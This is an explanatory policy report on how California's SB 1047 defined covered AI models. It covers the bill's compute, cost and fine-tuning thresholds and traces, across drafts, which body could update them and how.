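# Who would have updated SB 1047's thresholds: the Frontier Model Division, the Board of Frontier Models and the Government Operations Agency

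## The bill's thresholds and the first drafts, February to early June 2024

Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) was a California bill that would have placed safety duties on companies training the largest artificial intelligence models. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it on February 7, 2024. Three advocacy groups sponsored it (the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice), and a coalition of trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it. Both houses passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

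As passed, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) required a developer to secure a model against theft before training began, build the ability to shut it down, and publish a written protocol for testing whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties from weapons or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. Developers also had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General, who could sue them.

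All of this applied only to a "covered model", which the bill defined by numerical thresholds. Thresholds for AI become outdated quickly. Coverage can therefore change without a new vote of the Legislature, either because an agency changes the thresholds or because technology and prices change which models meet them. This report calls both kinds of change "regulatory drift". How much drift SB 1047 allowed varied by draft, and LegiScan, a bill-tracking service, lists twelve versions between February and September.

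### Why the bill counted arithmetic

An AI model is essentially a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights by repeatedly running data through the model, and each pass takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications. Each of these is a floating-point operation (FLOP), and the total over all of training is the model's training compute.

SB 1047 set its compute threshold at 10^26 operations. The bill's definition of a "computing cluster" covered linked machines with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at exactly 10^20 operations per second would take about eleven and a half days to reach the threshold. A real cluster with that maximum would take longer, because real clusters run well below their maximum.

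Fine-tuning is training a model on new data after its initial training. It usually takes far less compute than the initial training, but it can change what the model will do. A law about models therefore has to specify who is responsible for a model after someone else fine-tunes it.

Wiener explained the choice of 10^26 arithmetic operations in a statement that the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) printed in its bill analysis for an April 2 hearing. He argued that a model's average performance rises predictably with training compute, although performance on any single task is harder to predict. The largest models up to then had used only about 10^25 operations. Safety testers had found no hazardous capabilities in them, but had found warning signs that much larger models might have some. Wiener therefore considered it prudent to start testing at 10^26. His argument was that nobody could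 rule out danger above that threshold without testing, which is a weaker claim than that all such models are dangerous. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had used the same number to decide which companies must report to the federal government.

A compute threshold was also practical, because several of the bill's duties began before training, when there was no model to examine. Compute is one of the few things developers know in advance, because they have to budget for it.

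The Chamber of Commerce coalition objected that the bill equated size with risk, which made the definition both too broad and too narrow, because a small model can be more dangerous than a large one. This is true of individual models, and Wiener partly conceded it in his remark about single tasks. The objection is weaker against a threshold used to decide who must run tests, since the developer of a harmless large model would only have to do some unnecessary testing. The more serious problem is that a threshold based only on compute misses dangerous small models.

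### The February definition could widen by itself

The State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), in the first draft Wiener introduced, gave two main ways for a model to qualify. One was a compute test of more than 10^26 operations "in 2024". The other was a performance test, which covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly on common benchmarks, the standard exams researchers use to compare models. Industry practice and standard-setting organisations were to determine what counted as similar. A further clause covered models that fell short on one particular benchmark but otherwise had similar general capability. The draft set no minimum on the developer's spending.

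The compute test alone would have covered almost no models at first. The law firm DLA Piper, in *California's SB-1047* (2024), called the threshold "extremely high" and noted that existing foundation models had not reached it.

The performance test allowed the threshold to drift over time, but the February wording left the direction unclear because it didn't specify what a model's performance had to be similar to. DLA Piper summarised the test as performance similar to that of a state-of-the-art foundation model. On that reading, the bar would rise as the field advanced. An amendment of March 20 instead set the comparison with a model trained on more than 10^26 operations in 2024, and a model met the test if it had "similar or greater performance". This fixed the required performance at the level 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024, though the compute needed to reach that level could still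 change.

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance out of less compute. Suppose these improvements cut the compute needed by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years, a model matches the 2024 standard with only

10^26 / *g*^*t*

operations. If *g* were 2 (a number chosen purely for illustration), the effective line would fall to 5×10^25 in 2025, 2.5×10^25 in 2026 and 1.25×10^25 in 2027. By then it would sit close to the size of the largest models that existed when Wiener introduced the bill. More developers would come under the law every year, with no agency doing anything and no legislator voting.

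The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis recorded a concern that more efficient training would soon make the 10^26 threshold inadequate, and presented the performance test as the answer. The test was meant to keep covering models powerful enough to cause critical harm, however little compute they took to train.

It is less clear how much this would have affected the newly covered developers, because early drafts also let a developer avoid most of the duties by making a "positive safety determination" (renamed a "limited duty exemption" in drafts from April 16). One way to qualify was to show that the new model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than another model that already had the exemption. After a few years, many models would outperform one at the 2024 level, and its developer could use any of them that had qualified for the comparison. So coverage would probably have grown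 much faster than the burden. The developer would still have had to know that the law applied and sign a certification under penalty of perjury, and this route was unavailable if no stronger model had qualified.

### The words "in 2024"

Those two words caused some confusion. Read literally, they could limit the compute test to training done during that year. A training run of 10^27 operations in 2026 would then fall outside it, and only the performance test would cover it.

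The Senate Judiciary Committee addressed this in a footnote to its April analysis. It explained that the words "in 2024" had survived earlier redrafting by mistake and that Wiener had agreed to remove them from Section 22602(f)(1), which contained only the compute test. The California Legislature's April 8 text strikes the words from that test, as agreed, but leaves them in the performance test, where they let coverage widen. Anyone who read only the footnote might wrongly conclude that the 2024 reference point was gone.

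The committee also complained that it was unclear who decided which benchmarks counted for the performance test. The February draft had referred to industry practice and standard-setting organisations, which partly answered the question, but the March redraft dropped that phrase. The committee judged that the definition "suffers from a lack of clarity", and Wiener committed to working on it.

### What the Frontier Model Division could do

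The obvious candidate to decide such things was the new office that the bill would have created, the Frontier Model Division, inside California's Department of Technology. Its list of jobs in the February text was long. It would

- review the compliance certifications that developers sent in each year and publish summaries of what it found;
- issue guidance, standards and best practices, including more specific requirements under the developers' duties;
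- accredit outside parties, for three years at a time, to certify that developers followed those standards;
- advise the Attorney General on possible violations;
- charge fees to cover its reasonable costs, which went into a fund that it could spend only when the Legislature appropriated the money.

It also had to publish anonymised incident reports, draft model jury instructions and advise the Legislature on request, along with several smaller tasks.

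The Division had no power to raise or lower the 10^26 compute threshold under the February text or any draft from the next four months.

The Division could make the duties heavier for companies the bill already covered, but it could not bring new companies under the bill. Developers without a positive safety determination had to implement "all covered guidance", which included any applicable guidance the Division issued.

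The amendments of April 16 gave the Division a somewhat larger role in applying the definition of a covered model. They would have required it to issue guidance, by July 1, 2026, on "technical thresholds and benchmarks" relevant to deciding whether a model was covered. The Division had to consider how much compute had been used to train models with and without hazardous capabilities, as well as any similar thresholds in federal law, and to review its guidance at least every 24 months. It could not have used the guidance to update the 10^26 threshold, because that figure was written into the definition and guidance could only help people apply it. The guidance might have had some effect on the performance test, since advice about which benchmarks to use would in practice have shaped whether developers thought their models had passed.

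### The June 5 amendment

The Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on May 21, 2024, according to Tech Policy Press. The performance test was still in the bill then, but amendments on June 5 removed it. The bill-tracking site FastDemocracy lists these as "author's amendments", so they came from Wiener and not from a hostile committee.

The official text of that date confirms the wording. In it the California Legislature struck out both of the old tests and substituted a single definition with two conditions, which a model had to meet together:

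- more than 10^26 operations had gone into its training, and
- "the cost of that quantity of computing power" came to more than $100 million.

Developers were to calculate the cost of training from average market prices for cloud computing at the time, so the same measure applied whether a company owned its chips or rented them. From 2026, the $100 million threshold would rise each year with California's consumer price index. Wiener said the aim was to focus on well-resourced developers while "leaving startups free to innovate without any new burdens", according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*.

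The same amendment set the first numerical threshold for fine-tuning. Until then, any modified copy of a model counted as a "derivative" of the original, however much further training it had received, and the original developer had to take precautions against its misuse. Only a model trained entirely independently was not a derivative. Under the amendment, a copy stopped being a derivative once somebody had fine-tuned it with more than 25 percent of the compute used to train the original. For an original trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold was 2.5×10^25. Developers who let others fine-tune their models had to give them enough information to tell whether they had exceeded it. A fixed number replaced the percentage about two weeks later.

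The amendment answered most of the committee's complaint about clarity, because a developer could count operations and look up prices without arguing about which benchmarks mattered. The cost was still an estimate "reasonably assessed by the developer", so two honest companies with costs near $100 million might reach different conclusions about whether their models were covered. But the test was far easier to check than a forecast of benchmark scores. The Division's role shrank accordingly. Its guidance on coverage now concerned only relevant "information", whereas the April text had referred to thresholds and benchmarks. Its only new task involving the numbers was to publish the inflation-adjusted dollar amounts each year.

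The amendment also meant that technical progress could narrow the law's coverage over time instead of widening it. Better training methods could no longer bring smaller models under the law, because performance no longer counted. A model now had to meet both the computing and cost conditions, so one trained with just over 10^26 operations could fall outside the law as computing became cheaper.

The June 5 text provided no way to change the compute threshold if it proved to be wrong. Models trained with 10^25 operations might turn out to be capable of critical harm, or models trained with 10^26 might turn out to be harmless, and in either case California would have needed a new statute. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) raised both possibilities in its analysis for a June 18 hearing. Among its own new amendments, it proposed letting the Division update the compute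 thresholds from 2027.

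## The Division gains the power to update, under a new Board, June to early August 2024

The Assembly's privacy committee heard the bill on June 18, and the June 20 text included its amendments. This version was the first to let a state office change the compute thresholds without a new vote of the Legislature.

The amendments also made crossing a threshold matter more, because they abolished the limited duty exemption. From June 20, the bill applied the full set of duties to every covered model.

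### Why the committee wanted adjustable thresholds

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), its staff's analysis for the hearing, gives the committee's reasons. The committee thought it "possible, but unlikely" that GPT-4, one of OpenAI's leading models, could cause a critical harm, but also that better training data and model designs might one day make a model trained with 10^25 operations dangerous. The European Union had already set a comparable threshold at that level.

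The committee also considered whether the threshold could become too low. Five years later, developers might be training models with 10^27 or even 10^29 operations, and rigorous tests of a 10^26 model might be pointless. An unchanged threshold would then overwhelm the Division with harmless models.

The committee saw a "more serious issue" with the fine-tuning threshold, which the amendments set at 3×10^25 operations. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least that much compute created a new covered model and became responsible for it. The committee doubted that the original developer could guarantee a model's safety after other people had trained it further with nearly that much compute.

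It supported this with a rough comparison. Leaked specifications, which it warned might be unreliable, suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). OpenAI's documentation indicated that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens, which is one token for every 65 million in the original training. For a given model, compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, so the same ratio applied to a model trained with 10^26 operations gives about 1.5×10^18 operations, or about one twenty-millionth of the fine-tuning threshold.

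These figures show how little evidence there was for 3×10^25, and they suggest that the committee thought the threshold was too high. A lower threshold would relieve the original developers of some responsibility but bring more of the people who fine-tune their models under the law. The figures don't show that 200,000 tokens can make a safe model dangerous, because a change in behaviour can be as harmless as a change in tone.

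### A Board to supervise the Division

The June amendments newly empowered the Division to adjust the compute thresholds and accredit the auditors whom developers would have to hire from 2028. Because one office would now decide both who had to follow the law and how strictly, the committee created the Board of Frontier Models to supervise the Division, and moved the Division from the Department of Technology to the Government Operations Agency.

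The Board would have five members starting January 1, 2026. The Governor would appoint three, subject to Senate confirmation: one from the AI industry, one from academia and one from the open-source community, whose developers publish models for others to use and modify. The Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee would appoint one member each. The Governor could also appoint an executive officer to run the Board, and dismiss that person at will.

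The Division would still write the regulations, but it is unclear how much control the Board would have had over them. The text put the Division under the Board's "direct supervision" but didn't require a Board vote on new thresholds, and it set no terms of office or voting rules. Wiener had promised the committee that he would keep working on the Board's structure and responsibilities, but the July 3 text did not fill these gaps.

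That text reduced the Division's influence over how strictly the law applied. The Division would no longer accredit auditors, and would only issue guidance on how to conduct an audit. Developers had to "consider" its guidance, whereas the February draft had required them to implement it. Setting the thresholds was now probably the Division's most important power.

### The July 3 update clause

The California Legislature's July 3 text required the Division to issue regulations updating the definition of a covered model by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. The updated definition had to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted national and international standards. It also had to apply to the models that "pose the greatest risk" of causing or enabling critical harms. In choosing the numbers, the Division had to take into account

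- how much compute had gone into covered models identified as reasonably likely to cause or enable a critical harm;
- similar thresholds in federal law, guidance or regulations;
- input from academics, industry, government bodies and the open-source community.

If the Division had missed the 2027 deadline, the existing thresholds would have stayed in force until it adopted a regulation.

| Number | Starting value | Who could change it |
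|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold for initial training | 10^26 operations | The Division, by regulation |
| Cost floor for initial training | $100 million | Only the Legislature, apart from automatic inflation adjustments |
| Fine-tuning threshold | 3×10^25 operations | The Division, by regulation |
| Cost floor for fine-tuning | None | Only the Legislature could add one |

These criteria set only loose limits. "Greatest risk" is a comparison, so some models will always be the riskiest, even if none is dangerous. The phrase also does not specify how many models belong in the group.

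The first factor on the list was a poor match for the committee's reasons because it applied only to covered models that looked dangerous. It excluded both of the committee's examples, since a dangerous 10^25 model would not have been covered and a harmless 10^26 model would not have looked dangerous. The Division could still have used such evidence as part of the scientific literature.

The cost floor limited the Division much more firmly. With a compute threshold of *T* operations and a price of *p* dollars per operation, the two conditions for newly trained models covered only training runs larger than

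max(*T*, $100 million / *p*).

Suppose 10^18 operations cost $1, so that a run of 10^26 operations costs exactly $100 million. The Division could then have raised the threshold to 10^27 and exempted all smaller runs. Lowering it to 10^25 would have covered nobody new, because a 10^25 run would cost only $10 million. If prices halved, the smallest covered run would be at least 2×10^26, whatever the Division did. A lower threshold would have mattered only if runs below 10^26 cost more than $100 million.

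The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged part of this problem, writing that the Legislature might have to change the cost floor if 10^26 models became cheaper than $100 million and proved dangerous. But the committee's own example of a dangerous 10^25 model had the same problem, and the Division probably could not have brought it under the law. For newly trained models, the Division could use its update power mostly to narrow the law.

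As prices fell, the bill would also have treated similar companies differently. In a June coalition letter, the International Center for Law & Economics (2024) objected that a company whose model met the definition would remain regulated "in perpetuity", while a competitor could train a model six months later for less money. The objection was correct, because the bill fixed a model's cost using prices at the start of training.

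The letter also predicted an adversarial relationship in which the Division would investigate companies' finances to check that they weren't training covered models. The July text gave the Division no explicit power to inspect the financial records of a developer below the thresholds, but the Division could request records from cloud companies about customers who bought enough compute to train a covered model.

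### Wiener's defence and Andreessen Horowitz's reply

On July 1, Wiener (2024) defended the thresholds in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. Y Combinator is a startup incubator, and a16z is the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had published its own open letter against the bill a week earlier, according to Fortune (2024).

Y Combinator had complained that 10^26 was a poor regulatory threshold because the technology was still evolving. Wiener said he understood the concern, but defended the number as a clear way to exclude models that current evidence showed to be incapable of critical harm. He also noted that no publicly released model had yet reached it. The Division's new authority to change the threshold, using the latest science and advice from researchers, industry and open-source developers, would in his view let the law adapt over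 time as people learned more about risk.

Wiener repeatedly assured startups that the bill didn't cover them, because it applied only to models costing over $100 million to train. That was true of newly trained models. Elsewhere in the letter he acknowledged that the bill could also cover developers who used "massive amounts of compute significantly finetuning a model". He did not mention that the Division could change the fine-tuning threshold as well.

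Andreessen Horowitz (2024), which had investments in nearly 100 AI companies, replied on August 2 that the thresholds were "arbitrary and shifting" and would increasingly apply to startups.

The firm considered the $100 million floor largely meaningless, because many AI startups had raised well over that amount to pay for training. But the bill counted only the market price of the compute used to train a single model. A startup could raise $100 million, spend it on salaries, data and several smaller training runs, and never reach the floor. To be covered, its model would also have to exceed 10^26 operations.

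Andreessen Horowitz's most specific prediction was that the number of covered models would "at least triple within the year". It counted three existing models above 3×10^25 operations (Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and probably GPT-4), up from none 16 months earlier, and said training compute was growing by a factor of 4.1 a year. The count used the wrong threshold, because 3×10^25 applied to compute spent fine-tuning a model that was already covered. These three models were newly trained, so their threshold was 10^26. By Wiener's account, no publicly released model was covered.

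The growth rate is a better argument. At 4.1 times a year, training runs would grow from 3×10^25 to 10^26 operations in about ten months, so the law would probably have begun to cover models soon without any action by the Division. It would not necessarily have covered startups, though. The firm relied on Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost. For newly trained models, this counts against the firm's argument, because cheaper computing makes it harder to reach $100 million.

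The firm also compared the bill to US export controls of the 1990s, whose limits on "supercomputers" would cover today's smartphones. This is a fair criticism of fixed thresholds, but also a reason to let someone update them.

Andreessen Horowitz objected to that as well, claiming that the bill put "no requirements or guardrails" on the Division's power to change the thresholds "and otherwise amend" the definition. It was wrong about the lack of requirements or guardrails. The firm cited only the definition of a covered model, but the definition referred to Section 11547.6, which contained the criteria. It could have argued more convincingly that the criteria were too vague to stop a determined regulator.

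The second part is probably wrong too. The clause listed only the two compute thresholds as things the update would contain, although it referred broadly to updating "the definition". The definition left only those two numbers for the Division to fill in.

No update procedure would have fully satisfied Andreessen Horowitz. Speaking for the firm in an earlier interview, Anjney Midha argued that the dollar floor had "the same fundamental flaws" as the compute threshold, because both regulated models instead of their malicious uses.

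### The missing cost floor for fine-tuning

Andreessen Horowitz was right that the bill covered fine-tuned models regardless of cost, but it overstated the bill's reach by saying that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. The July text defined a developer as someone who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one with enough compute to meet the threshold, so a startup that made smaller changes would not have had a developer's duties.

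But from 2027 the Division could set the fine-tuning threshold, and no cost floor limited how low it could go. At the illustrative price of $1 per 10^18 operations, 3×10^25 operations cost $30 million, which few startups would spend on fine-tuning. A threshold of 10^24 would cost $1 million to reach, and one of 10^23 would cost $100,000. Even if the Division changed nothing, a tenfold fall in prices would cut the cost of reaching the original threshold to $3 million, so Moore's Law did support the firm's fears about fine-tuning.

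A startup that crossed a lowered threshold would have had to write a safety protocol, certify its compliance every year under penalty of perjury and, from 2028, pay for annual audits. Cloud companies might also have had more to do, because the bill required them to identify any customer whose purchase was sufficient to train a covered model, and its definition of a developer treated fine-tuning as one way of training such a model.

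The Division would still have needed evidence to lower the fine-tuning threshold. The original model had to be a covered model, and it would have been hard to argue that thousands of cheap modifications were among the models posing the "greatest risk". An extremely low threshold was therefore unlikely. A moderate reduction was much more plausible, especially since the committee had already suggested that small amounts of fine-tuning could matter. The Division could have set the threshold at any level its criteria supported, and those criteria didn't mention cost.

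### Anthropic's request for a threshold that could only rise

Anthropic (2024), the company that makes the Claude models, offered on July 23 to support the bill if the Legislature made a long list of changes. It warned that the Division would have "very wide latitude" and that its "opinions or political agenda" might lead it to harm startups and independent developers as well as the largest companies. Anthropic's main concern was that an office with no experience building frontier models would set safety standards in a field without established best practices. The warning about latitude and politics also applied to the thresholds, because the Governor would choose three of the Board's five members and its executive officer, and the criteria were loose enough that different administrations could set different thresholds from the same evidence.

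Anthropic proposed abolishing the Division and letting the Government Operations Agency raise the threshold for covered models, but not lower it. The agency would have to use notice and comment, publishing a proposed rule and considering the public's responses before adopting it. The July text already required stakeholder input, and California's Administrative Procedure Act generally requires notice and comment for state regulations, so the new element was the ban on lowering the threshold.

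This would have changed less than it seems for newly trained models, since the cost floor already made most reductions ineffective. The proposal was broader than the July text in one respect. Anthropic described the threshold as 10^26 operations and more than $100 million, which suggests that the agency could have raised the dollar amount too. Only the Legislature could have extended the law to a cheaper model that turned out to be dangerous.

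Anthropic's changes would have made the most difference to the fine-tuning threshold. The company asked to replace the number of operations, which the Division could have lowered, with a dollar amount starting at $10 million.

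## The Division is abolished and the final procedure takes shape, August 2024

The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed SB 1047 on August 15, 2024, with amendments from Wiener that abolished the Frontier Model Division. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, wrote in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* (2024) that some stakeholders had worried about "excessive institutional overhead". The new wording appeared in the text of August 19, and the last changes followed on August 22, about a week before the final votes.

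### Where the Division's work went

By July the Division had twelve numbered tasks. The amendments gave the three that Calvin considered most important to the Government Operations Agency, which already existed. They moved the filings to the Attorney General and dropped most of the remaining tasks.

| The Division's task in July | Who had it after August |
|---|---|
| Updating the compute thresholds | Government Operations Agency |
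| Guidance on preventing critical harms | Government Operations Agency |
| Guidance on how to conduct audits | Government Operations Agency, now as binding regulations |
| Receiving compliance filings and incident reports | Attorney General |
| Publishing summaries of the filings and anonymised incident reports | Nobody |
| Advising the Attorney General and drafting model jury instructions | Nobody |
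| Guidance and advisory committees on AI emergencies and open-source AI | Nobody |
| Charging fees | Nobody |
| Publishing the inflation-adjusted dollar amounts | Nobody, although the amounts still rose automatically |

Unlike the Division, the agency would have had the power to issue binding rules for auditors. The audits would have started in 2026, but the rules weren't due until January 2027, so the first auditors would have had only "best practices" to follow.

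The agency would also have known less than the Division. Developers' compliance statements and incident reports now went to the Attorney General, and the bill didn't require the Attorney General to share them. The agency had to consider which models looked dangerous when it set the thresholds, and these documents would have been some of the best evidence. It could still have read the redacted safety protocols and audit reports that developers now had to publish. The agency had no dedicated income for this work either, since the amendments deleted the Division's fees and the fund that would have held them.

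### The agency would write the rules and the Board would approve them

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version both houses passed, required the Government Operations Agency to issue the threshold regulations and the Board of Frontier Models to approve them before they took effect. The Board could block a new threshold, but the bill gave it no power to write one or to amend the agency's.

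Many accounts misstated who would update the thresholds. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) stated that the Board "updates the covered model thresholds". Zvi Mowshowitz's mostly careful *Guide to SB 1047* (2024) attributed the power to the agency in one passage and to the Board in several others. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) made the opposite mistake, describing the Board as only advising the agency.

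Some accounts did not reflect the August amendments. Digital Policy Alert's *Adopted Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* listed the Division as part of the bill that the Assembly passed on August 28. *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, from ASIS, an association of security professionals, confused the Division with the Board of Frontier Models and described a five-member board called the Frontier Model Division. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, and the unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* described the arrangement correctly.

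If the Board had set the thresholds, five of its nine members could have changed who the law covered. Under the actual text, the agency had to propose a change and the Board had to agree to it, so either could block it.

### The nine-member Board

The final text enlarged the Board from five members to nine, starting on January 1, 2026:

- the Governor would appoint five, subject to Senate confirmation: a member of the open-source community, a member of the AI industry, and experts in AI safety, in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
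- the Speaker of the Assembly would appoint two academics with expertise in AI;
- the Senate Rules Committee would appoint two members, with no required background.

The Governor still chose five members, a majority of the Board. Under California's general rule, a majority of a public body can act for it unless the statute provides otherwise. SB 1047 set no voting rule, so those five could have approved or rejected a threshold by themselves. The Governor also appoints the head of the Government Operations Agency. Board approval was therefore a check by outside experts more than by the Legislature, although the Senate could refuse to confirm a nominee.

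The final text added conflict-of-interest rules, which the August 19 text lacked. Board members could not take instructions from anyone, do other work incompatible with their duties, or hold a financial stake in any organisation that the Board regulated. The Board did not regulate any organisation itself, so the last restriction presumably applied to companies subject to the rules it approved. That would have ruled out most employees of the largest AI companies, so the industry seat would probably have gone to someone from a smaller company or to a former employee who had sold their shares.

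Members could serve for at most eight consecutive years, and they served at the pleasure of whoever appointed them. This weakened the ban on taking instructions, because a Governor who disliked an appointee's vote could replace them.

### How an update would have worked

Suppose that in early 2026 the agency suspected that 10^26 operations was too low and wanted to double it.

The Government Operations Agency would first have gathered evidence and stakeholders' views, because the factors it had to consider were nearly the same as in July. It would then have drafted a regulation.

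SB 1047 did not describe the next steps or exempt the agency from California's Administrative Procedure Act. Under that law, the agency would have had to publish the draft with its reasons and an assessment of the economic effects, accept written comments for at least 45 days, hold a public hearing if anybody asked for one, and respond to the comments in writing. A separate state office, the Office of Administrative Law, would then have checked that the regulation was clear, necessary and within the agency's powers.

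The Board had to approve the regulation before it took effect. The bill did not specify whether the Board should do this before or after the Office of Administrative Law's review, though it would make little sense to send that office a rule the Board might reject.

Once the regulation was in force, any interested person could have asked a court to declare it invalid, for example because it conflicted with the statute or because the agency lacked substantial evidence that it was necessary. A developer newly covered by a lower threshold would have had a reason to sue. The court would probably have upheld a reasonable number supported by decent evidence, because it would not have decided afresh what the best threshold was.

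The Administrative Procedure Act gives an agency one year from publishing its proposal to finish the rulemaking, and SB 1047 required new regulations every year, so the agency might have spent most of its time either preparing an update or defending the last one.

If the agency had adopted nothing before January 1, 2027, the original numbers would have stayed in force until it did. The bill did not specify what would happen if the Board rejected a regulation. In later years, the previous year's regulation would have remained in effect. The first year was less clear because the original definition applied "until the regulation is adopted". If the agency had adopted a regulation and the Board had rejected it, that wording might seem to end the original definition without replacing it. A court would almost certainly have avoided that result by keeping the original numbers.

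### What the agency could change

The July text required the Division to update "the definition" of a covered model, which Andreessen Horowitz read as a power to rewrite it. The final text ruled out that reading by requiring the agency to update "both of the following thresholds in the definition" and naming the two compute thresholds.

Within those limits, the agency could raise or lower either number. Anthropic had asked for a threshold that could only rise, but Wiener did not accept that.

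The California Legislature's August 19 text also changed the standard for setting the thresholds. In July, the definition had to apply to models that posed the "greatest risk" of critical harm. The August 19 text replaced this with "significant risk", and the final text kept the change. The agency would therefore have had to judge how dangerous models actually were, rather than only compare them with each other. If it had concluded that no existing model posed a significant risk, it could have raised the thresholds above all of them. If it had concluded that many did, it would have had a better legal argument for covering them all than under the July wording, which suggested a small group at the top. The bill did not define "significant", so the new standard probably gave the agency more discretion in both directions.

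### The $10 million floor for fine-tuning

The most important change for startups was a second cost floor, for fine-tuning. From August, a fine-tuned model became a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The agency could change the number of operations but not the dollar amount. Calvin called this a "permanent fine-tuning threshold" and said smaller fine-tuning runs would never create obligations, although the Legislature could still change the threshold by passing another law.

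The August amendments set a minimum cost for fine-tuning, which the July text had lacked. Brookings later listed Andreessen Horowitz's claim that the bill covered fine-tuning "regardless of training costs" among the misrepresentations of SB 1047. The claim was correct when the firm made it on August 2, but became wrong when the amendments appeared.

The final text also required one developer to do all of the qualifying fine-tuning. Several users often fine-tune the same open-source model, and a developer may not know how much fine-tuning earlier users have done. If five companies had each spent $3 million on the same model in turn, the law would not have covered any of them. Calvin expected ordinary legal principles to stop companies from splitting up a run to avoid the threshold.

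The amendment also seems to have introduced a drafting error. Original developers remained responsible for "covered model derivatives", and the new text defined a fine-tuned derivative as a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. Taken literally, this meant that a copy fine-tuned for $1 million was neither a covered model nor a derivative, so nobody was responsible for it. That can't have been the intention. Mowshowitz read the bill as making the original developer responsible for such copies, and a court would probably have agreed, because the bill was to be interpreted liberally to serve its purposes.

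### How far down the agency could reach

The two cost floors limited how much the agency could widen the law, and the limit depended on the price of computing. The cost of a training run is

operations ÷ (operations per chip-hour) × (price per chip-hour).

Nvidia's H100, a standard chip for training AI models in 2024, has a maximum speed of about 9.9×10^14 operations per second for the kind of arithmetic that training commonly uses. Assume that a real training run achieves 40 percent of this. One chip then does

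9.9×10^14 × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.4×10^18

operations in an hour, and 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs $140 million. The cost falls to exactly $100 million at a price of about $1.43.

The table repeats the calculation for four illustrative prices. Newer chips differ in speed as well as hourly price, but only the cost per operation matters, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 at $2 an hour is equivalent to an H100 at $1 an hour.

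| Price per H100-hour | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys | Cost of 3×10^25 operations | Operations that $10 million buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4.00 | $281 million | 3.6×10^25 | $84 million | 3.6×10^24 |
| $2.00 | $140 million | 7.1×10^25 | $42 million | 7.1×10^24 |
| $1.00 | $70 million | 1.4×10^26 | $21 million | 1.4×10^25 |
| $0.40 | $28 million | 3.6×10^26 | $8 million | 3.6×10^25 |

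At $2 an hour, lowering the compute threshold for new models from 10^26 to 7.1×10^25 operations would have covered somewhat more models. Lowering it further would have had no effect, because smaller runs would have cost less than $100 million. At $1 an hour, lowering the threshold would have had no effect, because the smallest run expensive enough to be covered would have used 1.4×10^26 operations, which was already above the threshold.

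Mowshowitz was "very confident" that 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million by January 2027, when the agency's first regulations were due. On these assumptions, an H100-hour would have to cost less than $1.43, or newer chips would have to bring an equivalent improvement. If so, the agency could have extended the law to more newly trained models only by reversing an increase it had made earlier. Mowshowitz therefore argued that the agency could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This is wrong about the legal text, but it was a reasonable prediction of the effect on new models.

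The prediction is weaker for fine-tuning. Mowshowitz also presumed that 3×10^25 operations would cost less than $10 million by 2027, which requires a price below about 48 cents an hour, a third of the price needed for new models. Between 48 cents and $1.43, the agency could not have covered more new models by lowering their threshold below 10^26, but it could have covered more fine-tuned ones by lowering theirs. At $1 an hour, it could have reduced the minimum cost of a covered fine-tuning run from $21 million to $10 million. Very few startups spend that much on fine-tuning a single model, so this remaining power was much less threatening than the power in the July text.

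The agency still could not have extended the law to a model trained with 10^25 operations, the Assembly privacy committee's example of a dangerous model. Such a training run costs about $14 million at $2 an hour per chip, and would exceed $100 million only at a price above $14 an hour. Only the Legislature could have extended the law to models that cost $100 million or less to train.

### How critics received the new arrangement

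As Anthropic had asked, the amendments abolished the Division and gave its power over the thresholds to the agency the company had suggested. They also narrowed coverage of fine-tuned models more than the company had asked. Anthropic had proposed replacing the compute threshold with a $10 million cost threshold, but the final text required a model to exceed both. At $2 an hour, a $20 million fine-tuning run would have been covered under Anthropic's proposal but not under the bill's initial thresholds.

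On August 21, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", although the company was not certain. Amodei described the new version as halfway between the original and Anthropic's proposal. He said only that the thresholds had been debated extensively and clearly focused on models requiring substantial resources. He didn't repeat the request for a threshold that could only rise, perhaps because the cost floors had made the question less important.

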